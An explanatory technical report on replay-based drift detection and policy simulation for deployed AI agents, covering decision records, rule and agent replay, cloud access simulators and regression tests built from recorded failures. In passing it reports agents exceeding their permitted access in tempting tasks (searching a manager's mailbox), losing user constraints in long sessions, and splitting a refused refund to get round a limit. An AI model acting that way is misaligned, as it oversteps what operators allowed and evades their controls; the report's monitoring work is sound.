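# Replay-based drift detection for deployed AI agents

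## What replay compares, and what can drift

Replay-based drift detection checks whether an AI agent still decides cases as it did before. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up an order or paying out money, and carries them out through software tools. For each decision, the organisation running the agent can store a *decision record* containing the input, the context, the rules and versions in force, the tool calls, their results and the final action. Weeks or months later, it can put the same cases through its current rules or agent and count the *flips*, which are cases where the replayed decision differs from the decision it is compared with. *Drift* is a change over time in the decisions made on comparable cases. Flips are the evidence for drift, and much of the difficulty is working out what caused them.

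"Policy" can mean two of the things that can change. In compliance work it is a written rule, while in machine learning it is whatever maps a situation to an action, which for an agent means its behaviour. *DNative-Twin* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a paper on recording and re-running the business decisions of agents, uses the word both ways, for purchasing rules and for the "action policy" of the agents that apply them. This report uses *rules* for written constraints that software checks, and *agent version* for the model, the prompt (its standing instructions), the tools and the settings that together produce behaviour. Which term applies to a constraint depends on where it is written. A refund limit in a rule file is a rule, but the same limit in the prompt is part of the agent version, so editing it there changes the agent.

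### One refund, decided twice

Suppose a shop's agent can approve refunds of up to $200 without asking anyone. In March, a customer requests a $180 refund for a coat that arrived torn. The agent looks up the order, finds the status "delivered" and approves the refund. When the same request is replayed today, the agent refuses it.

The simplest explanation is that the shop has cut the limit to $150. In that case, the shop wanted the agent to refuse, and the agent may not have changed since March.

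Alternatively, the agent version may have changed. Someone may have added a line to the prompt asking for a photograph of the damage, or switched to a newer model. The version can also change without any action by the shop if it uses a *hosted model*, which a provider runs and users reach over a network without being able to see its internals or keep them from changing. The auditing framework in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) records both the model name the researcher requested and the name the provider reports, because a requested name may not always refer to the same model.

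The facts behind a decision may also have changed. If the order's status is now "refunded", refusing a second payment is correct even with the old limit and the old agent. The stored state of the world that a decision relied on, here the order status, is its *snapshot*. Pang and colleagues construct a purchasing example in which the rules stay at version 7, but a new risk alert about the supplier triggers an existing escalation clause. A request that was previously recommended for approval is now escalated.

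Finally, a decision can flip even when nothing has changed, because agents vary from run to run. An agent that approves this request 19 times in 20 will sometimes refuse it. The *noise floor* is the share of decisions that flip when an unchanged agent version is replayed against itself. A share of flips is weak evidence of change unless it exceeds that floor.

Repeating a replay helps rule out chance as the reason a result changed, but it doesn't settle which of the other causes is responsible. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reran archived evaluations of coding agents six times each. In 23 of them (1.19%), the majority of reruns disagreed with the archived verdict, and in each of those cases all six did. Seven of the 23 disagreements did not reproduce in a second execution, so even a consistent change in verdict can be partly due to the set-up.

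A difference between two runs can also have more than one cause. Pang and colleagues label each difference by source (state, configuration, tool, random variation or deliberate revision) and allow several labels at once. They count both rule changes and changed evidence as "state". Separating the two is more useful for a shop, since a manager changes a limit on purpose while an order's status changes by itself.

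### Why replay the same cases

A fifth source of change is the mix of cases, which can move the overall approval rate even if the agent would still decide each case the same way. Suppose that in March 80% of requests concern damaged goods and 20% a change of mind, and that the agent approves 95% of the first kind and 40% of the second. The approval rate is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 84%. If the mix later becomes half and half, someone watching only the live average would see it fall to 67.5%, even though the agent and the rules are the same.

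The opposite error, where a change in traffic hides a change in behaviour, is harder to notice. Suppose a new agent version is stricter with both kinds of request, approving 90% of damaged-goods requests and 30% of the others, while damaged goods grow to 90% of traffic. The live rate is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 84%, the same as before. Replaying the March cases through the new version gives 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 78%, which is below the original 84%, so the change is visible. The main benefit of adding replay to live monitoring is that it compares both versions on the same cases, so a change in traffic can't be mistaken for a change in behaviour or hide one.

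A replay set contains only what customers asked for when the shop recorded it. If the shop began selling phones in June, records from March can't show how the agent handles a request about a cracked screen. The set also lacks requests that a web form rejected before they reached the agent. Adding recent cases helps, but a case first recorded in June can only reveal changes since then. Live monitoring at least shows that a new kind of request has arrived, so there is good reason to keep both replay and live monitoring.

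### Drift within a session

Several recent papers use "drift" for something that happens inside a single task or session. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) defines behavioural drift as starting at the step from which an agent's actions no longer fit any faithful way of doing the task. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that go beyond the access their task permits, for example by searching a manager's mailbox to draft a follow-up email. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) aims to detect "persona drift", in which a coding agent gradually loses the constraints its user set earlier in a long session.

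In all three, the standard is the task or the user's instructions. Replay measures drift across weeks or versions, where the standard is the earlier result for a comparable case. An agent can fail the first standard while meeting the second. The frontier-capable models that Cao and colleagues tested overstepped their bounds in 43% to 61% of runs, on tasks built to tempt them, and each model's rate barely changed when the researchers repeated the runs. An agent that overstepped at a steady 50% all year would be a serious problem, but it would not have drifted in the second sense. A new version that raised the rate to 60% on the same tasks would count as drift.

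### Three kinds of replay

*Rule replay* checks a recorded action against a set of written rules, without running the model. For the refund, software compares the recorded $180 with the $150 limit and returns a refusal, and it will do so every time. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) likewise states that exact replay of a model's reasoning may be impractical, but that rule decisions can be re-evaluated deterministically. Ordinary products already include rule replay. For example, Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* finds the access attempts from the last 90 days whose result would change under a proposed rule change.

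Rule replay shows whether today's rules would allow the March action. It cannot show how the agent would respond to a refusal. Under a $150 limit, the agent might offer $150 or pass the customer to a person.

*Agent replay* gives the recorded input and context to an agent version and lets it decide again. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay against a frozen environment. In a live rerun of the refund, the order lookup returns "refunded", so we can't tell whether the new prompt or the new status caused the refusal. With the snapshot in place, the lookup returns "delivered", as it did in March. If the March rules are also in place, a refusal points to the agent version or to chance. Khatchadourian also notes that freezing is difficult when a new version requests information that the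 old one never did. If it requests the customer's refund history and the March record has none, the experiment needs a stated way of handling the call.

*Partial replay* runs some steps of a recorded execution live and serves the others from the record. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) does this at "boundaries", the points where an agent calls the model, calls a tool or makes a routing decision. For example, a replay could serve the model's March proposal, "refund $180", from the record and run only the payment tool, with its new code. When the recorded steps all come first, they form a *prefix*, the fixed part of a conversation or execution that the agent version under test continues. Pang and colleagues distinguish three ways to handle each tool call: reusing the recorded response, querying a read-only copy of the tool, and substituting a stub that returns a declared result or failure.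 Reusing the response tests the steps that follow the tool call, while querying the copy also brings in the tool's present state.

| What changed | Rule replay | Agent replay | Partial replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit, from $200 to $150 | Detects it | Detects it if today's rule check is part of the run | Detects it if only the rule check is live |
| The model or prompt | Cannot detect it | Detects it, given repeated runs and a snapshot | Detects it if the model step is live |
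| The order's status | Detects it only if a rule depends on the status and receives today's value | Detects it with live lookups; a snapshot holds it constant | Detects it if only the lookup is live |
| Nothing (run-to-run variation) | No model runs, so none appears | Measures it by repeating an unchanged version | Measures it for the live steps |
| The mix of cases | Held constant | Held constant | Held constant |

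Before counting flips, someone has to define a decision. Khatchadourian lists several levels of comparison: the final label, the set of tools the agent used, their order, their arguments, and the results they returned. In one of his synthetic cases, an agent ran three times on a trade record with a negative price, and the recorded decision each time was to quarantine the record. Only the first run also called a tool that escalates the problem to a human. Comparing only the labels would miss this difference, which anyone who expected the escalation would count as a flip. For refunds, comparing approvals and refusals may be enough for a first count, but a shop that also cares whether the agent checked the order before paying has to compare tool calls as well.

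### What a decision record has to hold

Each kind of replay needs different fields, and a log that serves one may be useless for another.

| Field | In the refund case | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and time | Request number, date and hour in March | All three |
| Proposed action with its arguments | Refund, $180, order number | Rule replay; partial replay if the model step is not live |
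| Snapshot | Order status "delivered" | All three, wherever a decision depended on it |
| Rule version, and the clause that decided | Limit of $200 | All three |
| Input and full context | The customer's message and everything else sent to the model | Agent replay; partial replay if the model step is live |
| Agent version | Model name requested and reported, prompt, tool definitions, settings | Agent replay; partial replay |
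| Tool calls in order, with arguments, results and errors | Order lookup, then payment | Controlled agent replay; partial replay |
| Result and final action | Approved, $180 paid | All three, as the point of comparison |
| Marks for masked or missing fields | Card number removed | All three |

Rule replay needs the least recorded data. Open Policy Agent is a program that evaluates written rules for other software, and its *Decision Logs* documentation describes an entry with an identifier, the input, the result, the revision of the rules, a timestamp and a list of erased or masked fields. This is enough to replay a decision unless a rule fetched outside facts while it ran. The log can hold a cache of such lookups, intended partly for "decision replay", but Open Policy Agent drops the cache when an entry grows too large to upload. The decisions that relied most on outside data are therefore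 among the most likely to lose their cache. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds the specific clauses that produced each decision, so that a reviewer can trace a disputed refusal to the line responsible.

For agent replay, the record has to contain what the model received and the settings that actually applied. Khatchadourian's logs listed a temperature of zero (temperature governs randomness) for requests to one provider, but those requests had omitted the setting, so the results describe the provider's default. His software also filled in a standard label whenever it could not read a decision from the output, and the log did not distinguish these labels from real ones. A replay against such a record could report that a decision had flipped when the agent had never made one.

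Partial replay needs the input and output of every step that will not run live. Chawla and Koul point out that serving a step from the record is faithful only if its output depended on the recorded input alone, a condition that fails when the step also reads a clock or a database. The record also needs to preserve the order and identity of events. Jarmak (2026) observes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that when a transcript shows two payment messages, readers usually cannot tell whether the payment ran twice or one payment was recorded twice. She proposes separate records for sending the request, its external effect and saving the result.

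A log can list every action without recording enough to reconstruct it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a database call logged without the query and the returned data. Pang and colleagues measured the effect of such gaps in 300 artificial test instances, 90 of which a reviewer should have marked as unresolved. Software given only the structure of the recorded decision found none of the 90. It found 60 when it was also given the replay conditions, including the state of the tools, and all 90 when verification results were added. The researchers injected these faults themselves, so the proportions will not carry over to a working system. But missing information should hide differences there too, as it did when the log left out a tool's timeout and the two runs looked alike. A case with a missing field should be marked "undecidable" and the missing record named, as *Auditable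 Claims about AI Agents* (2026) prescribes. Counting it as "no flip" would make drift look rarer than it is.

More logging increases the privacy risk, since these records also hold customers' messages and payment details. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers capture reasoning traces and rejected plans as well as inputs and tool calls. The traces and plans help explain a flip afterwards, but a replay needs them only if the agent fed them back into its own context. Masking protects people but can remove a value that a rule tested. Styra's DAS product, which manages Open Policy Agent logs, therefore signals to the rules that a replay is running, so that they can read a harmless substitute field. Short retention may also make a replay impossible. By default, Styra keeps decisions searchable for three days and archived for fourteen,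 so the March refund would be gone before the end of April.

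## Replaying logged requests against changed rules

Rule replay is easiest to understand in a system without a language model. Google Cloud's customers write *allow policies*, which give a principal (a person or a program's account) a role on a resource, such as a database or a storage bucket. Removing a role can lock out someone who still needs it. Policy Simulator lets an administrator look for such cases before making the change.

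### Google Cloud's Policy Simulator

Suppose an administrator plans to take the Organization Viewer role away from one user. Google Cloud describes four steps:

1. Fetch the organisation's access logs for the last 90 days.
2. Replay the logged attempts under the current rules, in which the user has the role.
3. Replay them again under the proposed rules, in which the user does not.
4. Compare the two sets of results and report the differences.

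Both replays apply the rules that a resource inherits from the folder or organisation above it. If a user loses a role in one project but holds the same role across the whole organisation, they keep their access and the simulator reports no change. Someone who compared only the text of the two rule files would expect the user to lose access.

The simulator replays logged requests under the current rules because the outcomes in the log may be out of date. A request that succeeded in March may already fail today because of some other change. Comparing the March outcome with the outcome under the draft rules would wrongly attribute that failure to the draft.

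Suppose the refund shop logged 1,000 refund requests in March, when the limit was $200. It has since cut the limit to $150 and is now considering $120.

| Amount requested | Requests | Recorded in March ($200) | Current rules ($150) | Proposed rules ($120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $120 | 700 | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Over $120, up to $150 | 80 | Approved | Approved | Refused |
| Over $150, up to $200 | 90 | Approved | Refused | Refused |
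| Over $200 | 130 | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Comparing decisions under the current and proposed rules gives 80 flips, all caused by the proposal. Comparing the recorded decisions with those under the current rules gives 90 flips, which is the drift since March. Comparing the recorded decisions with those under the proposed rules gives 170 flips, which mixes the drift with the proposal's effect. This mixed comparison can also hide a change completely. If the shop considered going back to $200, it would show no flips, although the change would reverse 90 of today's refusals.

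A manager deciding on the $120 limit needs the 80. An auditor checking whether the March decisions would still stand needs the 90. Whether the shop must then reopen those refunds depends on its duties, not on the replay.

Google's product does not always separate the two. It has another simulator for *deny policies*, which block access even when a role would grant it. According to Google Cloud, this simulator replays each principal's most recent attempt to use a permission on a resource and compares the result with the log. It reports access as revoked if the attempt originally succeeded but "the proposed changes or another deny policy" would now block it. An administrator could therefore hold back a harmless draft because of a block that a colleague added last month. Submitting the current rules as the proposal first should reveal those earlier blocks.

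### Unknown results and missing logs

The allow-policy simulator can also return "unknown", which gives nine combinations of current and proposed results.

| | Proposed: access | Proposed: no access | Proposed: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Current: access** | No change | Access revoked | Access potentially revoked |
| **Current: no access** | Access gained | No change | Access potentially gained |
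| **Current: unknown** | Access potentially gained | Access potentially revoked | Access unknown |

An unknown result means that the simulator lacked the information to evaluate the attempt. The person running it may not have permission to see a role, a rule or the members of a group. Access may also depend on a condition, which this simulator does not support. Because of these cases, the count of flips is a range. If 40 attempts are marked as revoked, 25 as potentially revoked and none as fully unknown, the true number of losses is between 40 and 65.

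The simulator covers only a few resource types, including storage buckets, databases and virtual machines. If a draft affects permissions on any other type, such as an AI Platform model, the simulator lists those permissions as untested. It gives no such warning for *downscoped* credentials, which are short-lived tokens that carry part of another account's access. Removing the role from the account that issues the tokens can cut off everyone who relies on them, so an agent that uses these tokens could lose its access without appearing in the results.

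The simulator also may not replay the full 90 days of logs. A simulation can replay at most 5,000 logs and fails if the project or organisation has more. Google Cloud's *gcloud iam simulator replay-recent-access*, the reference page for the command-line version, instead describes replaying the most recent 1,000 logs. An agent making 1,000 logged calls a day would exceed the 5,000-log limit in under a week. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator v1 API* warns that the logs may also leave out the most recent seven days. To interpret a result of "no changes", a reader needs to know how many attempts the simulator replayed and from which dates.

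### Uber's simulator

Uber built a similar tool for its own access rules after an accidental change to one service left Uber Eats customers unable to modify their orders. Uber reports that about 10% of its manual rule changes remove a permission, which can cause an outage, and that many of the others could grant more access than intended. The tool runs inside the console where employees edit the rules. It replays logged requests on two copies of the rule-checking software, one with the current rules and one with the proposed rules, and produces a report in about 30 seconds. Like Google, Uber says it replays requests against the current rules because the recorded results reflect an older state of the rules.

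The report can become outdated while a change waits for review, because colleagues may alter other rules that affect the same service. Reviewers can therefore rerun it. They can also select several pending changes and test their combined effect.

To make the simulator fast, Uber keeps only the distinct combinations of actor, action and resource from its detailed logs, which go back 30 days. A request made 100,000 times a day therefore counts the same as one made once. This is enough to find out whether a change would break anything, but not what share of decisions would flip. The method would not work for the refund agent, because every refund has the same actor (the agent), action (refund) and resource (the payment system). 1,000 requests would be reduced to a single entry without an amount, which could not be used to test a new refund limit.

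Uber's simulator cannot yet handle rules that look up attributes at run time, and Google's cannot handle conditions. Both tools are good at checking identity, such as whether an account may open a database. But rules for agents often depend on the content of the request, such as the size of a payment or the state of an order.

### Checking an agent's tool calls

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running agents, checks the content of requests as well as identity. Agents on the platform can reach their tools through a gateway. Customers can attach rules to that gateway, which then checks each call before the tool runs. AWS made this feature generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

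AWS's *Policy Overview* gives the example of an agent that asks to refund $450 on order 12345. The gateway turns this into a request in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. The user's login token supplies the principal and some facts about it, including the username "refund-agent". The tool call supplies the action, "process refund", and its arguments, the order number and the amount. One rule permits "refund-agent" to process refunds below $500, so the gateway lets the call through. The gateway refuses a call if no rule permits it or if any rule forbids it.

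AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says that the platform logs every such verdict. To replay a request, the organisation also needs the facts from its token and all its arguments. Cedar then gives the same verdict on the same request, which AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* presents as one of the main reasons for using the language.

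The replay has to supply the original time of the request, with the same care as the other inputs. One rule in that article uses the current time to forbid refunds more than 90 days after the order date. Suppose the customer ordered the torn coat on 1 March and asked for a refund on 20 March, which the rule allowed. If the shop replays the request on 1 July with the clock set to July, the order is 122 days old and the rule refuses the refund, although nobody has edited the rule.

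CapFence, a small open-source tool for checking agents' tool calls, gives an example in its *Replay Engine Model* in which an agent has asked to transfer $5,000. Version 1 of the rules requires a person's approval for transfers above $1,000, while version 2 refuses transfers above $2,500. Replaying the recorded request under version 2 changes the verdict from "require approval" to "deny". The outcome may still have been the same under both versions, because the approver could have rejected the transfer.

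The shop can also learn little about a rule change as a whole from one case. A $2,000 transfer needs approval under version 1, but the version 2 rule does not cover it. If version 2 replaces version 1 completely and the tool allows anything the rules don't cover, the new rules are stricter for large transfers and looser for medium ones. The shop would need to replay transfers of all sizes to notice this.

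Some advice in CapFence's documentation also applies to any such log. CapFence's log entries identify a request's contents by a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint, and *Replayability* describes storing the contents as optional. The hash can confirm that a document is the original, but nobody can recover the $5,000 from it. For incidents, *Replay Demo* recommends replaying the actions under the rules used at the time before trying a proposed update. The first replay serves as a control. If the old rules no longer produce the recorded verdict, the record is incomplete or the checking software has changed, and any changed verdicts under the new rules are suspect. *Replay an Incident* adds a check for altered log entries before the replay starts.

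AWS also lets an organisation test a draft rule on live requests. *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how the rule runs without affecting the requests, while the platform counts the decisions the rule would have changed. This test doesn't rely on old records, which may be missing fields. But the organisation has to wait days or weeks for enough traffic, and it learns nothing about past decisions.

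The platform tests each draft rule with the active rules but without the other drafts, so the results can be misleading. Suppose the limit is $200 and the shop has two drafts: one permits refunds up to $300, and the other forbids refunds above $200 without a photograph. The photograph rule shows zero flips because the gateway already refuses everything above $200. Once the shop raises the limit, the photograph rule will start refusing refunds between $200 and $300 that lack a photograph. Testing both drafts together, as Uber's reviewers can, would reveal this.

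### Requests that nobody has made yet

Logs and live trials cover only requests that somebody made, but for Cedar rules, mathematical analysis can cover the rest. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents a tool that translates two sets of rules into formulas and uses a solver to search for any possible request on which they differ. For each type of request, it reports whether the new rules are equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable (each set allows something the other refuses). *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis* introduced a similar tool, Margrave, in 2005 and argued that administrators should be able to see every request that moves from "deny" to "permit".

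The AWS article on choosing Cedar gives an example of a change that replaying a log can miss. A shop gives bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. Someone edits the exception so that it applies only to limited-edition orders above 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that it did not get before, even though the edit adds a condition and so looks stricter. Cedar's analysis classifies the edited policy as "more permissive". A replay would find the change only if the log contained a discount request for a limited-edition order of 50 to 200 items.

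However, the analysis does not show how many customers the change affects. It gives the same label to a loophole that no customer has come close to using and one that would have applied to a third of last month's orders. Once the analysis has identified what could change, it makes sense to run the replay to find out how often it would have happened.

### Rules that depend on earlier calls

A limit on single payments doesn't stop an agent from making many small ones. Cedar evaluates each request on its own, so it cannot express a running total. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can depend on the agent's earlier actions (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026).

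AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a trading agent that may trade at most $60,000 in one session. Trades of $15,000 and $22,000 go through. A third trade of $30,000 would bring the total to $67,000, so the gateway refuses it. If an auditor replays only the third request, without the session's history, it passes, and the decision appears to have changed even though the rules have not. To avoid this false result, the auditor has to replay the whole session in order.

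A changed rule also changes the history that later calls depend on. Suppose a session contains completed trades of $15,000, $22,000 and $18,000, a total of $55,000, and the firm wants to know what a cap of $35,000 on completed trades would have done. The first trade passes. The second would bring the total to $37,000, so the new rule refuses it. For the third, the answer depends on which history the replay uses:

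- With the recorded history, $37,000 has already gone through, the third trade would make it $55,000, and the rule refuses it. The replay shows two flips.
- With a history rebuilt under the new rule, only $15,000 has gone through, the third trade makes it $33,000, and the rule allows it. The replay shows one flip.

The rebuilt history is the right one for this rule, since a refused trade never completes. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, AWS handles the same problem on its live platform by ending open sessions when a customer adds or updates a history-based rule, because their recorded history no longer matches the rules. The platform also records refused calls as errors and completed calls as responses, and a rule that looks for responses ignores the errors. A replay that refuses a call likewise has to change its entry to an error before moving to the next call.

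Timing can also produce false flips. InfoQ retells an example from AWS in which an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at once, under a total cap of $5,000. If the rule counts only completed transfers toward the cap, all three pass, because none has completed when the others arrive. If it counts requested transfers, it blocks the third. But if a replay under the completed-transfers rule lets each transfer finish before starting the next, $4,000 has already gone through when the third arrives, and the rule blocks it. The result differs from the record even though the rule is the same. The log therefore needs separate times for each request and each response.

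It also needs to preserve where each session began and ended. The platform applies the $60,000 cap to each session separately, so two sessions of $40,000 each stay under it, but a replay that joined them would report refusals. The organisation also has to keep its own copy of the events, because AWS deletes them from a session's history after 24 hours.

These demands are a nuisance, but replay is more valuable for history-based rules than for simple ones. According to InfoQ, Cedar's formal analysis does not work on rule sets that contain history-based rules, so replaying past sessions and running live trials are the main ways to find out what a change would do.

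### Separating changed rules from a changed world

Many rules depend on facts that are in neither the request nor the session, such as the amount left in a budget. Auditable, another small open-source tool, focuses on these facts. In its main example, the rule is that a payment may not exceed the budget, and Auditable records an agent paying a supplier $4,200 when the budget is $10,000. When the budget is later $3,000, the payment fails the new check and the tool reverses it. USC's *auditable*, the project's University of Southern California page, states that the ledger in the example is only for demonstrations and tests.

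Auditable's *LIVE* sets out four possible verdicts:

| Verdict | When the tool returns it |
|---|---|
| Allow | The action passes on the live state |
| Rollback | It fails on the live state but passes on the snapshot |
| Block | It fails on both |
| Human review | The rule cannot decide |

The tool checks the live state first and stops if the action passes. Suppose the agent paid the $4,200 when the budget was $3,000, and a manager later raised the budget to $10,000. The tool would return "allow", although the agent broke the rule at the time. That verdict is reasonable for deciding whether to reverse a payment, but a reviewer looking for the agent's mistakes would miss this one.

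"Block" is ambiguous for a different reason: the tool applies the same rules to both states. If those are today's rules, a payment that fails on both states may have been wrong from the start, or the organisation may have tightened the rules since. To tell which, the reviewer also needs to replay the payment on both states under the old rules, making four replays in total.

| | Snapshot | Live state |
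|---|---|---|
| **Old rules** | Should reproduce the recorded verdict; if not, the record or the checking software is at fault | Shows the effect of the changed world alone |
| **New rules** | Shows the effect of the changed rules alone | Shows what would happen to the same request today |

A reviewer who compares the recorded verdict with the verdict under today's rules and today's state is comparing opposite corners of this table. If the two verdicts differ, the reviewer knows that something has changed, but not whether the rules or the state made the difference. The other two corners, where only one of them has changed, can usually show which it was.

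Suppose the new rule requires every payment to leave a reserve in the budget. The old rule, applied to the snapshot, approves the $4,200 payment in every row below because $4,200 is less than $10,000.

| New reserve | Live budget | Old rule, live state | New rule, snapshot | New rule, live state | Cause of the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $3,000 | Refused | Approved | Refused | The budget |
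| $6,000 | $9,500 | Approved | Refused | Refused | The rule |
| $6,000 | $3,000 | Refused | Refused | Refused | Either would have been enough |
| $2,000 | $5,000 | Approved | Approved | Refused | Only the two together |

In the last row, the smaller budget still covers the payment, and the original budget would have left plenty in reserve. The payment fails only because the budget was reduced and the rule was also made stricter. Someone who tests these changes one after the other would blame whichever they tested second.

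Live state can also mislead the reviewer, because it may include the effects of the decision under review. If the $3,000 is what remains after the $4,200 payment, checking the payment against it counts the payment twice. Without the payment, the budget would be $7,200, which is enough. Similarly, the order in the March refund case now has the status "refunded" because the agent refunded it. The reviewer has to remove the old decision's effects from the live values before using them.

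### What the log leaves out

A replay can only show changes to decisions that are in the log. If an account needs a permission only to prepare the annual accounts, a 90-day log probably won't contain the request, and the simulator will show that removing the permission affects nobody. Replays miss more when an organisation loosens a rule. Customers and agents who know that the limit is $200 have little reason to ask for $250, so raising it to $300 may lead to many more new approvals in practice than the replay shows.

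AgentCore can widen this gap. According to AWS's article on choosing Cedar, the gateway removes tools from the list it shows an agent if the rules would always block them. This keeps the agent from trying forbidden tools, so the log contains no requests for them. Replaying the log against a new rule that permits such a tool will show no change, even if the agent would use the tool often once it was allowed.

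The recorded requests also depend on earlier verdicts. In AWS's trading example, the agent has to load a client's portfolio before rebalancing it. If new rules refuse the loading step, a replay may count the rebalancing request as a second refusal, even though an agent that could not load the portfolio might have stopped or asked the adviser for help instead. The first flip in each session is reliable because the new rules would have given the same verdicts up to that point. Later flips depend on a guess about what the agent would have done, so it is safer to count the sessions that contain a flip than to add up all the flips.

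Loosening a rule creates the opposite error. Suppose the gateway refused a $180 refund under the $150 limit, and the agent then split it into two refunds of $90. A replay with a $200 limit approves all three requests, for a total of $360 in refunds on one coat. But with the higher limit, the first request would have gone through and the agent would have had no reason to make the other two.

Finally, rule replay never runs the model, so it misses any change in the agent's own behaviour. Every replayed verdict could match even if a more lenient model were paying out twice as much as the shop did in March. Rule replay also misses changes in tool code, unless someone runs the new code on the recorded calls.

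## Turning a recorded failure into a repeatable test

Chronicle, the partial-replay tool by Chawla and Koul, runs new code on recorded calls. Its main use is to turn a past failure into a *regression test*, which developers run after every change to check that a fault they fixed has not come back.

An agent's failure is hard to turn into a repeatable test because model output varies from run to run. *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a developer who takes the prompt from a damaging run, sends it to the same model and sees it work. The agent may still make the same mistake for the next customer, and the developer can't test a fix against a failure they can't reproduce.

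### Recording a run

Chronicle's users mark each boundary (a model call, tool call or routing decision) with one line of code. Each time the agent passes a boundary, Chronicle saves an *envelope*, a fixed record of the input, the output and details such as the model version and sampling settings. It removes secrets before saving. It files the envelopes by name and count, so a model call that runs three times in a loop leaves a first, second and third envelope.

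In a full replay, every boundary returns its recorded output, and no model or tool runs. Only the code between the boundaries runs, such as the lines that turn a model's answer into a tool call, so a full replay can test changes to that code. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes a similar feature that saves model calls to a "cassette" file and replays them with identical results.

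In a partial replay, the developer chooses which boundaries run live, and Chronicle *stubs* the others by returning their recorded outputs.

### A $1,000 order that sold $190,000 of stock

In Chawla and Koul's main example, a user asks an agent to sell about $1,000 of stock in a company called Acme. At $190 a share, that is about five shares. The model instead copies the 1,000 into the order's quantity field, and the order tool sells 1,000 shares for $190,000. The broker's system reports success and raises no alert, since 1,000 is a valid quantity.

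Nobody can guarantee that a model will never confuse dollars with shares, so the fix is a guard in the order tool that blocks orders above a certain value. To test the guard, the developer has to send it the bad order again. A new run of the model might ask for five shares, and the test would then pass whether or not the guard worked.

| Step | What happened in the recorded run | Full replay | Partial replay |
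|---|---|---|---|
| First model call | Ordered the sale of 1,000 shares | From the record | From the record |
| Order tool | Sold them for $190,000 | From the record | Live, with the new code |
| Second model call | Wrote the reply to the user | From the record | Live |

The test then *asserts* that the tool blocked the order, and it passes only if this assertion is true. In a full replay, the order tool never runs and Chronicle returns the recorded result, a completed sale, so the assertion fails whether or not the tool has a working guard. In a partial replay, the recorded order reaches the new code, so the result depends on whether the guard works.

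A developer could get much of this benefit without Chronicle. The write-up of Chawla and Koul's talk includes a short Python test that passes the bad order to the repaired tool, with the arguments typed in by hand. With Chronicle, the developer doesn't have to reconstruct those arguments, which is more useful when a failure depends on many earlier steps. Chronicle can also run the steps that follow the repaired tool.

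### How well the tests worked

Chawla and Koul tried the method on six incidents: the trade, a refund whose amount came from the order number, an invoice in the wrong currency, an email to too many people, a payout to a substituted account, and the deletion of a production file. For each, they ran the test on the tool without a guard, the tool with a guard, and a harmless rewording that left the guard intact.

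| Code under test | Correct verdict | Every step from the record | Tool live |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | Fail | Fail in 6 of 6 | Fail in 6 of 6 |
| Guard added | Pass | Fail in 6 of 6 | Pass in 6 of 6 |
| Harmless edit | Pass | Fail in 6 of 6 | Pass in 6 of 6 |

The comparison shows why the tool has to run, but it gives little evidence of how many real faults such tests would find. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, guards and assertions together, and acknowledge that the results only validate the mechanism. They also used a fixed program in place of the language model. Full replay gave identical results 20 times in a row, but neither the recording nor the replay involved a model whose output could vary. Each incident had just three steps, with no loops or retries.

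A second experiment tested whether the assertions would detect other faults in the guards. Chawla and Koul generated 192 *mutants*, copies of the guarded tools with one small change each, such as a different comparison sign or constant. A test catches a mutant if it gives a different verdict on the mutant than on the original guard. The partial replays caught 51 of the 192, and the full replays caught none.

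No test built from these recordings could have caught 110 of the 141 survivors. Some of those mutants changed code that the recorded input never reached, and others changed the guard without changing its decision on that input. Suppose the trade guard blocks orders worth more than $10,000. A mutant that raises the limit to $100,000 still blocks the $190,000 order, so the test passes, even though the tool would now allow a mistaken $50,000 order. The other 31 survivors still blocked the action but changed details that the assertion is designed not to check, such as a status label.

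The tests caught 51 (62%) of the 82 mutants that changed anything on the recorded input. No surviving mutant allowed the recorded unsafe action. This is good evidence that the tests protect against a repeat of the same incident, but a guard needs more than one test case. For the $10,000 limit, a developer could add orders of exactly $10,000 and $10,001. The tests also need to include an ordinary order that should succeed, because a broken tool that blocks every order would pass the incident test.

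### When the agent asks for something new

A replay *diverges* when the agent leaves the recorded path. For example, a new version of the refund agent might check the customer's refund history, which the March record doesn't contain.

Chronicle looks for divergence by counting the calls to each stubbed tool. The second call to a tool receives that tool's second envelope. The replay stops with an error if the new code makes more calls than were recorded, and it also stops if the code makes fewer. The developer then has to record the case again, which can be awkward for a rare failure because the model may not make the mistake on a new run.

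Counting the calls doesn't detect a change in their sequence. If a changed agent pays the refund before looking up the order, each stubbed tool still runs once and the check passes. Chawla and Koul suggest fingerprinting the whole sequence, but the version they tested doesn't do this. The paper also doesn't describe comparing the calls' arguments, so an agent that looked up the wrong order could receive the right order's status. Any call that the developer forgot to mark runs live and isn't checked.

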